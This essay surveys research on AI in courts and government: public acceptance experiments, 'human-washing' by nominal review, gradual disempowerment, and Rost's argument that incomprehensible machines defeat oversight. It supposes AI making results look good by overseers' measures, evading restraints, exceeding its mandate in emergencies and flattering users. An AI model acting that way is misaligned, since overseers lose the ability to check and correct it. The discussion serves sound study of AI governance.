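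The American dispute over the autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature in ink, shows the difference between making a decision and signing it. In 2005 government lawyers advised that a president can have a subordinate sign a bill for him, including by autopen, as long as the president himself has decided to approve it. Barack Obama did this in 2011 while in France. In March 2025 Donald Trump declared some of Joe Biden's pardons void, claiming that they had been signed by autopen without Biden's knowledge. That November he announced he was cancelling everything Biden had signed by autopen.

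Biden said he had made every clemency decision, but the New York Times reported that for some large groups of prisoners he had approved the criteria and not each name. This matters more than his use of the autopen, because if a president can validly pardon people by setting a standard that his staff apply, it is not obvious why software could not apply it. The software would have little to decide under a clear standard, such as a type of offence and a minimum time served, but nearly everything to decide under a standard such as "those who deserve mercy".

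### Whether human review can work

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, because they follow bad advice, override good advice, and seldom recognise which is which. He also thought that such policies do harm by making governments more comfortable with faulty systems and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the official who made the final decision.

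The court evidence supports part of this. Judges overruled the Public Safety Assessment often enough to show that they were paying attention, but they were no more accurate with it than without it. In a laboratory study by Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. Green concludes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. Someone who cares only about accuracy could instead conclude that the human should be removed from the decision.

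Better-designed review might work. Some of the 62 judges did improve on the algorithm, so a court could study what they noticed and train others to look for it. Agencies could also reward careful review where the machine's output is least certain, as Holstein and colleagues did, and test reviewers with planted errors, as airports test baggage screeners with fake weapons.

Caputo proposes that governments check whole AI systems as well as individual decisions. An agency would keep a dossier on each system it used, recording its purpose, its tests and every version. If a change to the system in effect changed the rules it applied, new public procedures would be required. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly, rather than simply deferring to claims of expertise. He thinks AI could also help courts and citizens understand complicated government decisions.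 The United States recently took three years to change one number in an air-quality standard, with 700,000 comments to process, and few people outside the agency could have followed the reasoning.

This addresses Banks's worry that a judge who sees one case at a time cannot spot a pattern. It would make government by machine more accurate and easier to correct, which may be most of what people want for tax assessments or benefit claims. It helps less when someone claims that a particular person had to decide. An audit could have shown that the Quebec arbitrator's software was right 99 per cent of the time, but the parties had chosen the arbitrator to decide their case.

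## Whether people accept decisions made by AI

Lord Sumption predicted that people would accept defeat less readily from a machine than from a human judge, which is a claim about descriptive legitimacy. Researchers usually test such predictions by describing a decision to members of the public, randomly varying whether a person or a machine made it, and comparing how fair or legitimate people think it was.

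### How much fairer a human judge seems

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia gave Americans stories in which a man called John Smith loses his case. In the first experiment, in September 2020, each of 1,710 participants read one of three stories. John fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says has a smudged lens, a court denies him bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, or he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter because a bank teller had a fatal heart attack when he waved a gun at her. Either a person or an algorithm made the decision, and the stories described both as highly competent.

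The researchers also varied whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. At a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words so the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. When the reasoning was easy to follow, the decider had used a flowchart, and John could use it to work out how much each factor had counted. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people.

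| Change to the story | Effect on fairness, 2020 | Effect on fairness, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Reasoning that people can follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People saw the algorithm as less fair, but only by about half a point. Which story they read made a bigger difference. A human arbitrator who refused the refund scored about 3.6, while an algorithm that imposed the maximum sentence scored about 4.4. The gap between person and algorithm was somewhat wider for the sentence than for the refund, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

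In the 2021 experiment, participants thought an algorithm that offered a hearing and clear reasoning was about as fair as a person who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". People still seemed fairer than algorithms that followed the same procedure, because both features helped human judges at least as much. But offsetting could matter in practice, since many human decisions involve no hearing and a machine might provide one cheaply. Outside the courts, Henning and Langenbach (2026) found in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* that giving reasons also made decisions by public bodies seem fairer.

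Chen and colleagues then estimated how much of the gap came from each of four beliefs about the decider. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, and doubts about the algorithm's thoroughness for 27 per cent. The belief that the algorithm did not understand John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and the belief that he had too little chance to speak for only 2 per cent. If these estimates are right, people prefer human judges mostly because they think humans judge better, and they could come to accept an algorithm with a good enough record.

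The estimates assume that nothing unmeasured affects both these beliefs and the fairness ratings. This is a strong assumption, and the researchers acknowledge they can't verify it. Someone who dislikes the idea of a machine judge for other reasons may also rate it as less accurate. Participants did doubt the algorithm's accuracy even though the story described it as accurate.

### A judge who barely looks

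Few governments propose to let an algorithm decide alone. More realistically, a human would review the algorithm's recommendation and make the final decision. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) compared this arrangement with decisions made by a human or an algorithm alone. In two experiments, 7,651 participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They again thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human, but adding a human with final authority eliminated the gap, even when that person's scrutiny was minimal.

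*Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Tinbergen Institute, 2025), an earlier summary of the research, describes the study design in more detail. Each participant assessed only one kind of court. Where a human judge took part, with or without an algorithm, the researchers varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief. In the more than 4,800 observations available at that stage, even a brief review closed the fairness gap completely.

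The researchers warn that courts could exploit this by using nominal human oversight to make a badly flawed algorithm seem legitimate. They call this "human-washing", presumably by analogy with greenwashing. Suppose a court's sentencing software is too harsh on young defendants. If the software passed sentence alone, people would be more suspicious and might demand evidence that it worked. If a judge glanced at each sentence and signed it, the defendants would serve the same time, but the suspicion would go away.

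The participants gave full credit to a judge's formal authority and did not seem to consider how much real authority she had. Public opinion therefore seems unlikely to ensure that human review is real, and courts and legislatures that want real review would have to check for it themselves.

More charitably, participants may have assumed that an experienced judge can spot a serious mistake quickly, or that she would have taken longer over a doubtful case. No participant saw both a brief review and a thorough one, so they could not compare the two. A defendant who learns that his judge spent two minutes on his file and an hour on someone else's might feel differently. Researchers could test this by showing the same person both reviews, or by revealing afterwards that the algorithm had made an error and the judge had missed it.

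Adding a human reviewer eliminated the gap between robot and human courts among White and conservative participants but only narrowed it among Black liberals. The 2025 summary also reported that Black participants saw a smaller difference between the two courts to begin with. Both findings would make sense if people who trust human judges less are less bothered by a machine replacing one and less reassured by a judge's approval. Such distrust would have some basis, given the longer sentences that Virginia judges gave Black defendants.

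### Which tasks people would give to AI

People seem to mind AI less when it only advises. The Japanese mock jurors, for example, showed no preference for a judge's recommendation over an AI's. The best evidence from outside rich countries comes from Kenya, where the courts have a backlog of about half a million cases. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* (Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,246 people there, a sample representative of the population by age, gender and region.

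Participants read about four rules and, for each, a person charged with breaking it. One rule forbids riding a bodaboda (a bicycle or motorcycle taxi) in a shopping mall, to prevent injuries to shoppers. Martin rides his into a mall to stop a violent attack. A court then decides whether he broke the rule, guided by legal research from either a human or a "special computer program".

Participants rated the legitimacy of decisions at 3.49 on a five-point scale when the program had done the research and 3.51 when the human had. The results were about 25 times more likely if the type of assistant made no difference than if it did, which is fairly strong evidence that most people did not care. They cared more about how the court interpreted the rule. Overall, they preferred decisions that followed a rule's purpose, though in Martin's case they leaned towards its wording.

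The study compared two assistants helping a judge who still decided the case, so it cannot show how Kenyans would react to a machine that decided alone. Current models can also do more than "legal research", and someone who accepts a computer that finds precedents may object to one that drafts the whole judgment.

Acceptance also depends on the kind of dispute. Fujita and Watamura (2026), in *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, asked 1,384 Japanese participants how acceptable an AI adjudicator would be in 46 legal disputes. Participants strongly preferred a human for disputes about personal relationships. They were more open to AI for disputes about institutions and procedures, but usually still preferred a human. A second study of 596 people found the same division. None of John Smith's cases involved a quarrel between people who knew each other, which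 may be why the gap varied so little among them.

In most of these experiments, people judge a stranger's case. Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan used real money in *Ruled by Robots* (2024). Their participants, more than 200 people in Britain and Germany, chose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute earnings between them. More than 60 per cent chose the algorithm, apparently not because they feared human bias. Yet participants rated human decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on what they received and whether the division fitted their own idea of fairness, and they reacted worst to divisions that followed no recognisable principle.

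### Replacing or outvoting politicians

Surveys give very different impressions of support for AI in politics depending on the question. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions. A 2021 survey by IE University in Spain found that 51 per cent of Europeans favoured giving some of their parliament's seats to an AI.

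Newer polls are just as mixed. In late 2025, 41 per cent of American voters under 40 would put an advanced AI in charge of public policy and 49 per cent were opposed, according to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of young voters would give artificial intelligence government power*. In the same poll, 36 per cent would let it determine people's rights, including freedom of speech and religion. But when YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults of all ages in spring 2026, only 23 per cent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 32 per cent to make unbiased ones.

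The respondents' age explains some of this, and so may the question's comparison of AI with politicians. A person who trusts AI very little can still prefer it to politicians she trusts even less. Support for an AI government in a poll may mostly reflect dissatisfaction with the present one, and people might withdraw it if an AI government were actually proposed. The article *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* describes surveys in Britain and Japan in which people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but deeply opposed to letting machines make democratic decisions.

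In the three British studies in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen, 2024), people wanted AI to have much less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts, and they preferred it to advise. But Gudiño-Rosero cites a 2024 finding that more than 60 per cent of people would approve of giving AI 25 per cent of the weight in a decision and politicians 75 per cent.

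A quarter of the weight might be a minor role if the AI only gave advice, but it would be a great deal of power if it meant a quarter of the votes. Suppose 75 politicians have one vote each, an AI has 25, and a bill needs 51 votes to pass. The bill would need 26 of the politicians (about a third) with the AI's support, and 51 (just over two thirds) without it. The AI would get its way on most questions that divided the politicians, although they would have three times as many votes. People who approve of the 25 per cent probably have a much weaker role in mind.

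### Whether people value procedure for itself

If people care about a procedure only because they expect good results from it, their attachment to human deciders should fade as machines improve. Engel's tax experiment with Mittone and Morreale offers some support for this view, because participants who paid for a vote seemed to want it mainly to steer the money. One voting rule gave all the money to the winner, another split it among the three most popular recipients, and a third divided it in proportion to the votes. The experimenters had chosen a list of organisations of which most students would probably like some but not all, so participants who left the choice to the random draw risked paying for something they disliked.

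The experiment could not separate this motive from a wish to have a say. Separating the two would require a default algorithm that was sure to pick recipients the participants liked as much as those chosen by vote. Participants who still paid to vote would then be paying to have a say.

Some evidence suggests that people value control for its own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured what participants would accept to give up a choice and compared it with what the choice was worth to them in money. On average, participants valued keeping the choice about 17 per cent more than their likely earnings could explain. But participants controlled the whole decision, whereas a voter has only a tiny share of control and a defendant has none.

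The hearings in John Smith's case may also have had some value apart from the result, since they made the procedure seem fairer even though he lost every time. But participants could have thought that hearings generally help courts get cases right. A medical question from Quinnipiac University (2026) has the same problem. It asked Americans to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than a human at reading scans. 3 per cent wanted to rely on the AI alone, 14 per cent preferred a human alone, and 81 per cent wanted both. Most respondents seem to have wanted a human involved whatever the results, but the question did not rule out that a human and an AI together would be more accurate than either alone.

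*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment on group decisions made with the help of AI. Participants' willingness to abide by a decision depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it seemed justified and transparent. Seeing how other people had voted, which was possible in one version, did most to make the outcome seem legitimate. In their comments, one participant liked knowing that "my vote counted just as much as everyone else", while another felt at a disadvantage because she could only vote yes or no and some people had explained themselves in interviews. Some participants suspected that the percentages they saw were invented, or wanted to know how someone had programmed the AI.

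A machine could meet most of these demands by publishing its reasons and the votes it had counted, but good decisions would not satisfy the demand for an equal vote. But these comments came from a small number of people, and they are better evidence of what people say matters to them than of what would make them obey.

### More trust and less control

A person can welcome what a government does with AI and still feel that she has less influence over it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, measured both reactions among 1,201 people in Britain. Each participant read three short descriptions, one about taxes, one about welfare benefits and one about the risk assessments that courts use for bail. Some descriptions had humans doing the work. Others had AI doing it, with benefits such as greater efficiency. The rest described the same benefits and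 added one of three warnings:

- The government becomes dependent on AI and loses the human skills it would need to take the work back.
- People cannot effectively challenge the AI's decisions.
- Nobody can properly assess how the AI reaches its decisions.

When participants read only about the benefits, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but their sense that the country was losing control over important decisions also rose, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Adding any one warning lowered trust below its level in the human version and made the sense of lost control much stronger, from an average of 4.14 when humans did the work to 5.43 with the warning about dependence. Between 66 and 71 per cent of those who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

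Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". A government adopts AI because it works, and the early gains encourage the government to hand over more. By the time the public notices what it has lost, the officials who could do the work without AI may have left.

The experiment supports part of this account by showing that the promise of efficiency and a sense of lost control can go together, and that explaining the risks changes people's minds immediately. It can't show how opinions change over years, because each participant answered within a few minutes. The researchers used the warnings to represent what the public might learn in the future, but people might also learn that the systems had become easier to challenge.

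The comparison with human government is also uneven. Only the AI versions included promises of specific improvements, so some of the extra trust may have come from the improvements rather than from the use of AI. And participants read no warning that human officials can be hard to challenge or understand. A description of a slow tax office that gives no reasons for its decisions might have lowered trust just as much.

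### From acceptance in a survey to acceptance in life

Researchers have mostly asked people to imagine AI making decisions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys and another 12 per cent on experiments within surveys. Most covered Western and Northern countries, and the United States alone accounted for 28 per cent. Hardly any dealt with artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at almost any mental task. There is therefore little evidence of how the public would react to a machine that clearly governed better than people do.

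Participants in the experiments that used stories had little at stake. Those in the British study earned 90p for about six and a half minutes, and the defendant, John Smith, was fictional. A real defendant has much stronger reasons to look for faults in a procedure that has gone against him. He may also know far less about it than the participants did, because a court may not tell him that AI drafted his sentence or how long the judge spent reading the draft.

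In August 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled school exams, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted. The algorithm lowered almost 40 per cent of A-level grades, students protested in the streets, and the government abandoned the adjusted grades within four days. Students could lose university places, and the teachers' predictions were on average more generous. The students' anger therefore fits the view that people judge a procedure largely by what it does to them, but many also objected to being graded by a formula that used their school's past results.

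Attitudes may also change with experience, in either direction. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia collected their data before ChatGPT existed, when few participants could have had a useful conversation with a machine. Tennis players got used to electronic line calls within a few years, though a wrong call is easier to forgive than a wrong prison sentence. A long record of good decisions could lead people to see AI decisions as just as fair as human ones, though one scandal could undo that. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people for years in places where AI decides cases, and measure whether they pay, comply and appeal as well as how they rate hypothetical cases.

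Even perfect evidence of this kind would show only whether people accept an authority, not whether they are right to. They may reject an accurate machine because they underestimate it, or accept a careless judge because they assume she has read the file. An instrumentalist should care about these mistakes, since a court that people refuse to obey produces bad results however good its judgments are. For Estlund and Pettit, an authority is not justified just because the public is content with it.

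## Whether human procedure can hold in the long run

People can be content with their courts and parliaments while losing influence over what these institutions decide. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could cause this without any machine trying to seize power. They expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state together, because each loss would make the others worse.

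### Why governments might stop needing citizens

Their argument about the state runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, do the country's work and fight its wars.
2. AI will become able to do most of this work, and governments will be able to live on taxes from the firms that use it.
3. A government that neglects its citizens will then lose much less than it would today, while one that insists on employing people may fall behind its rivals.
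4. Citizens may keep their votes and legal rights. But politicians will rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, so those rights will have less and less effect.

There is historical evidence that governments have needed their citizens. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after a war that had required millions of soldiers and munitions workers. Kulveit and colleagues also point to states that live on oil revenue and don't need to tax people much. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that growing oil income did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a country's existing institutions may matter a good deal.

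Pensioners are another reason for doubt. They do little paid work and are not drafted, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, presumably in part because they vote. But workers who expect to retire one day help pay for pensions through their taxes, and a country where nobody's work was needed would have no such workers.

The other steps are mostly forecasts. AI already does a good deal of office work, but no government could yet run on the taxes that machines would bring in. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, show how fast this might change. Suppose a machine that can replace a worker costs c_m, the worker needs c₀ to live on, and the machine's cost halves every two years. The machine becomes cheaper than keeping the worker alive after

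2 × log₂(c_m / c₀) years.

If a machine costs $1 billion at first and its cost halves about every two years, the cost will take about 40 years to fall to the $1,000 a worker needs. If the machine costs $100,000 at first, this will take about 13 years. The steady halving is an assumption, and the calculation applies only once a machine can do the job at all.

The claim that rights could remain in force but lose their effect is also a forecast, although it has precedents. Presidential electors and several dynasties of monarchs kept their titles after losing the power to decide.

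### Who would lose power

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence in this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he doubts that everyone would lose it unless AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers or users do not want. People who own shares or land would still have an income after wages disappeared, and AI could invest it for them. Presidents and the heads of AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a few people. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

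For most citizens, a vote that has no effect is equally useless whether a few people rule or nobody does. The difference matters more for finding a remedy, because people can at least identify and oppose a small ruling group.

Kulveit replied under Davidson's post that people who hold formal power may not keep real power. Britain's tax authority, for example, is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has very little say in taxes. Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, the people at the top might only sign what it produced, and if it served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asked in return why leaders would not see the problem coming and change the AI's goals. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, an official loses control because her adviser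 is good, and she never has a reason to object.

Another reader objected that kings gave up power under threat of rebellion and execution, which looks more like an open AI takeover than a gradual loss. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud gave the example of kings who became figureheads, and also that of the aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. English landowners had property and political connections and could see industry growing, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. This counts against Davidson's confidence in capital owners, though many of those families stayed rich for generations.

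Davidson also thinks that people could respond as the problem developed, with AI to help them. That depends on people getting accurate warnings, and Davidson describes how they might not. Companies could stop offering truthful AI because it made them look bad, while customers preferred AI that flattered them. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He thinks that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned and more competent AI could be a grave mistake, but this assumes that authority should depend on competence, and it will not persuade someone who thinks a verdict needs a jury.

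### Jobs that people want a human to do

Some work may stay human simply because customers want a person to do it. Korinek and Juelfs call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They say such jobs would survive only if people could tell humans from machines, still preferred humans when machines had a better record, and had enough income to pay for them. They do not predict that this will happen. They suspect that a well-designed artificial judge could be more accurate and more humane, and that a robot priest might make small mistakes on purpose so that nobody noticed it was a robot.

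A judge could keep her job through all this while a program takes over her decisions. The public can see her in court, but it can't see whether she or the program settled the case. Experiments on human-washing suggest that even a brief human review satisfies most people. Elsewhere in their paper, Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that still needs one worker to switch on the machines every morning. His labour is essential, but he makes no decisions. An official whose signature the law requires could end up in much the same position.

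Chess shows that people can also protect the decision itself from machines. As the economist Daniel Susskind discusses in *What Will Remain for People to Do*, audiences still want to watch people play, though computers have beaten the best human players for decades. They want the players to choose their own moves, so organisers search players for electronic devices and ban those who cheat. A court that cared as much about who reached its verdicts would have to police its judges in a similar way. The public would also have to accept more serious mistakes than chess audiences do, because a wrong verdict can send an innocent person to prison, whereas a weak move harms only the player.

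Susskind distinguishes preferring a human from believing that a human ought to decide. He expects preferences to give way if machines' results become good enough, since few people would insist on a human doctor or judge however much better the machine was. The same goes for moral views that give some weight to results. Only the belief that a human must decide regardless of results would hold indefinitely, and he expects even that belief to come under pressure as machines improve. Pure procedural legitimacy is a belief of this kind, but most people who defend juries or elections also care about how well they work.

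### Slow institutions and missing answer keys

Even a machine that everyone agreed was better would take time to change how a country makes decisions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations are slow to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi say in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that not even artificial general intelligence promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

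Slow change would give people time to respond, as Davidson hopes, but it would not by itself change the outcome. A court that hands its judgments to software over thirty years has handed over as much as one that does so in three. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to make serious reforms, not just resist change, and they criticise people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

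They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers can be checked and its performance on open-ended ones. A computer can test whether a program works, so developers can train AI on huge numbers of programming problems. Nobody has a similar test for good research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote for one of the group's evaluations.

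In a trial, software can check whether a cited case exists or a deadline has passed. It is much harder to check whether a witness lied, whether a driver took reasonable care or whether a burglar's sentence is the right length. Policy is even harder to check, because a country cannot repeat a decade to compare two pension reforms.

If the gap lasts, it will be difficult to prove that a machine gives better verdicts, and Estlund's doubter will still have reasonable grounds to object. But without an answer key, a machine's bad verdicts will also be hard to spot. Courts and ministries can easily measure its speed and cost, and might adopt it because it is fast and cheap. Human judges have no answer key either, so a minister could argue that the machine only needs to look no worse than they do. The gap protects human decisions only where an institution requires proof of better judgment before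 it delegates those decisions to a machine.

### When no human can follow the work

Machines might eventually become so capable that nobody could follow their reasoning at all. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this would break several safeguards at once:

1. People keep powerful institutions in check by asking for reasons, judging performance and contesting decisions.
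2. Each of these checks works only if someone outside the institution can understand what it is doing.
3. Humans are similar enough in ability for this to be possible, so one check can make up for another. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and politicians can appoint a different one.
4. If no human could understand a machine's decisions, all the checks would fail together.

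Several checks protect much less when they all fail on the same decisions. Suppose each of three checks misses one bad decision in ten. If they fail independently, only one bad decision in a thousand gets past all three. Now suppose the checks work this well only when the overseers understand a decision, and catch nothing when they don't. If the overseers understand 99 per cent of the bad decisions, about 1.1 per cent get through, which is eleven times as many. If they understand half, about half get through, and a fourth check would make almost no difference.

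Rost distinguishes between hidden reasoning and reasoning that humans cannot understand. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score whose developer kept its workings secret, provided they received warnings about its limits. The developer could have ended the secrecy by publishing the formula, but publishing everything about a far more capable machine might not help anyone understand its reasoning.

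Officials already approve much work they can't follow. A minister may license a nuclear power station without being able to check the engineering. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes how American legislatures and courts oversee expert agencies. Congress has to give an agency a principle to guide it. Courts then check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, even when the judges can't tell whether its answer was right. Officials can also judge experts by their results. Legislators who had never seen the Bank of England's economic models could see that inflation had reached 11 per cent.

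So oversight often needs less understanding than Rost's argument suggests. But when a minister can't follow the engineering, other engineers can, and some of them would speak up about a dangerous design. If no human could follow a machine's work, only other machines could check it and warn her. Rost adds that such a machine might be able to make its results look good by the measures its overseers used. His argument is therefore strongest for decisions such as going to war, where results are slow or disputed, and weakest where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as when someone who couldn't make a key tests it in the lock.

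One objection to Rost is that his conclusion was inevitable because he took his standards from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can understand their rulers. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for courts, central banks and other existing institutions. This shows that the standards do not rule out everything, but an instrumentalist such as Arneson could still reject them.

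### What it would cost to keep real authority

Kulveit and colleagues wrote that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. There are several partial remedies, but each would put a government or firm that adopted it at some disadvantage to rivals that did not.

**Reserving the choice of aims.** *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "non-delegable core" of governing authority for which humans must remain accountable however good the machines become. Caputo suggests that humans might keep control of decisions such as whether to use autonomous AI in war. Reserving the choice of aims for humans has few drawbacks where aims rarely change. A company's board can set its goals once a year, and the British government seldom changes the inflation target. The drawbacks are much greater where aims and methods are hard to separate.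 An army whose officers approve every new target will be slower than one that lets its machines choose. Engin and colleagues also warn that a state fails the public if it refuses to use a system that would materially improve people's lives.

**Requiring reasons before the advice.** Caputo would make the AI give reasons. A rule could also require officials to record their own decisions and reasons before seeing the AI's recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that made people think before accepting a computer's advice, including one that made them answer first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people rated the most effective ones lowest.

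The main drawback is the extra time. Suppose a judge needs four hours to decide a case unaided and 20 minutes to review a draft. Doing both takes 260 minutes, 13 times as long as reviewing alone. If she did both in a random tenth of her cases and only reviewed the draft in the rest, the average would be 44 minutes, a little over twice as long as reviewing alone. She would stay in practice and learn how often the AI's draft differed from her own decision. A bank that did the same with loans would answer some customers hours after its rivals had, and would probably lose them.

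Rost considers making a machine's mandate revocable by having its authority lapse unless humans renew it. Rome similarly limited its dictators to six months, and Cincinnatus is said to have resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC. Rost thinks this worked because dictators lived among people who could judge and punish them. The limit eventually failed, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Renewal can also become a habit. The law that allows Britain to keep its armed forces expires unless Parliament renews it, and Parliament has done so routinely for centuries.

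A machine's mandate could also grow between renewals. Rost expects legislatures to give a successful system more to do, and to forgive it for exceeding its powers in an emergency. To refuse renewal, a government would need people who could take over the work, and would have to pay and train them even when it did not need them. A firm that did the same would be keeping staff its competitors had dismissed. Withdrawing a system suddenly can also be disruptive. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer.

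Rost thinks people could consult several AI advisers with different aims, which could check one another. There is some evidence that this helps people judge what they cannot see for themselves. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two language models argued for opposite answers to questions about a text that the human judges could not read. The judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate. But those questions had right answers, and the judges saw quotations that a computer had checked against the text. In a debate about whether a criminal sentence is fair, there is no such text to check the arguments against.

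A second opinion from software is cheap compared with employing more people, so this remedy would put a government or firm at little disadvantage in routine work. The disadvantage is greater in a crisis, when someone has to decide which adviser to believe. Advisers trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

**Training AI to respect human procedure.** An AI system could refuse to act outside its mandate, or withhold its draft until the official had recorded her own view. Rost doubts that anyone yet knows how to guarantee such restraint in a machine that could evade it. The machine might accept limits because its developers had given it the right values, but ensuring that it has those values is again the alignment problem. He leaves open that the system might decide for itself that human trust was worth keeping.

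If developers solved this, the system would cost little extra to run. It would still delay its users, though, and an impatient firm could switch to a more compliant model. A law that applied to every developer would remove that temptation, but Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make the law hard to enforce.

### Competition and agreements to keep humans deciding

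Rivals could agree that all of them would keep people in charge. Davidson thinks the leaders of a few states and companies could manage this, because they would have to deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose two states each gain 3 a year if both keep thorough human review, and 1 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that state gains 5 and the other nothing. Let δ be how much a state values next year's gain compared with this year's. If one state's cheating leads both to drop review from the following year, keeping the agreement pays as long as

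3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 0.5.

This assumes that each state finds out within a year if the other has cheated. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but another state can't see whether an official still reads what she signs. If detection took five years, the agreement would hold only if δ⁵ were at least 0.5, so δ would have to be at least 0.87. Leaders may be less patient than that. One of Kulveit's co-authors, replying to Davidson, suggested that some people would knowingly let their AI take over after a hundred years in exchange for wealth and power until then.

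Competition presses harder on some offices than on others. Armies have to face other armies, and commercial arbitrators can lose business to faster ones abroad. But a criminal defendant can't take his case to a country with quicker courts, and a parliament can't lose seats to a foreign one. The pressure on juries and criminal judges comes mostly from case backlogs and tight budgets, as it did when England's government tried to curb jury trials. A country can relieve that pressure by paying for more courtrooms, judges and jurors, if its voters still have enough influence over the budget to insist on it.
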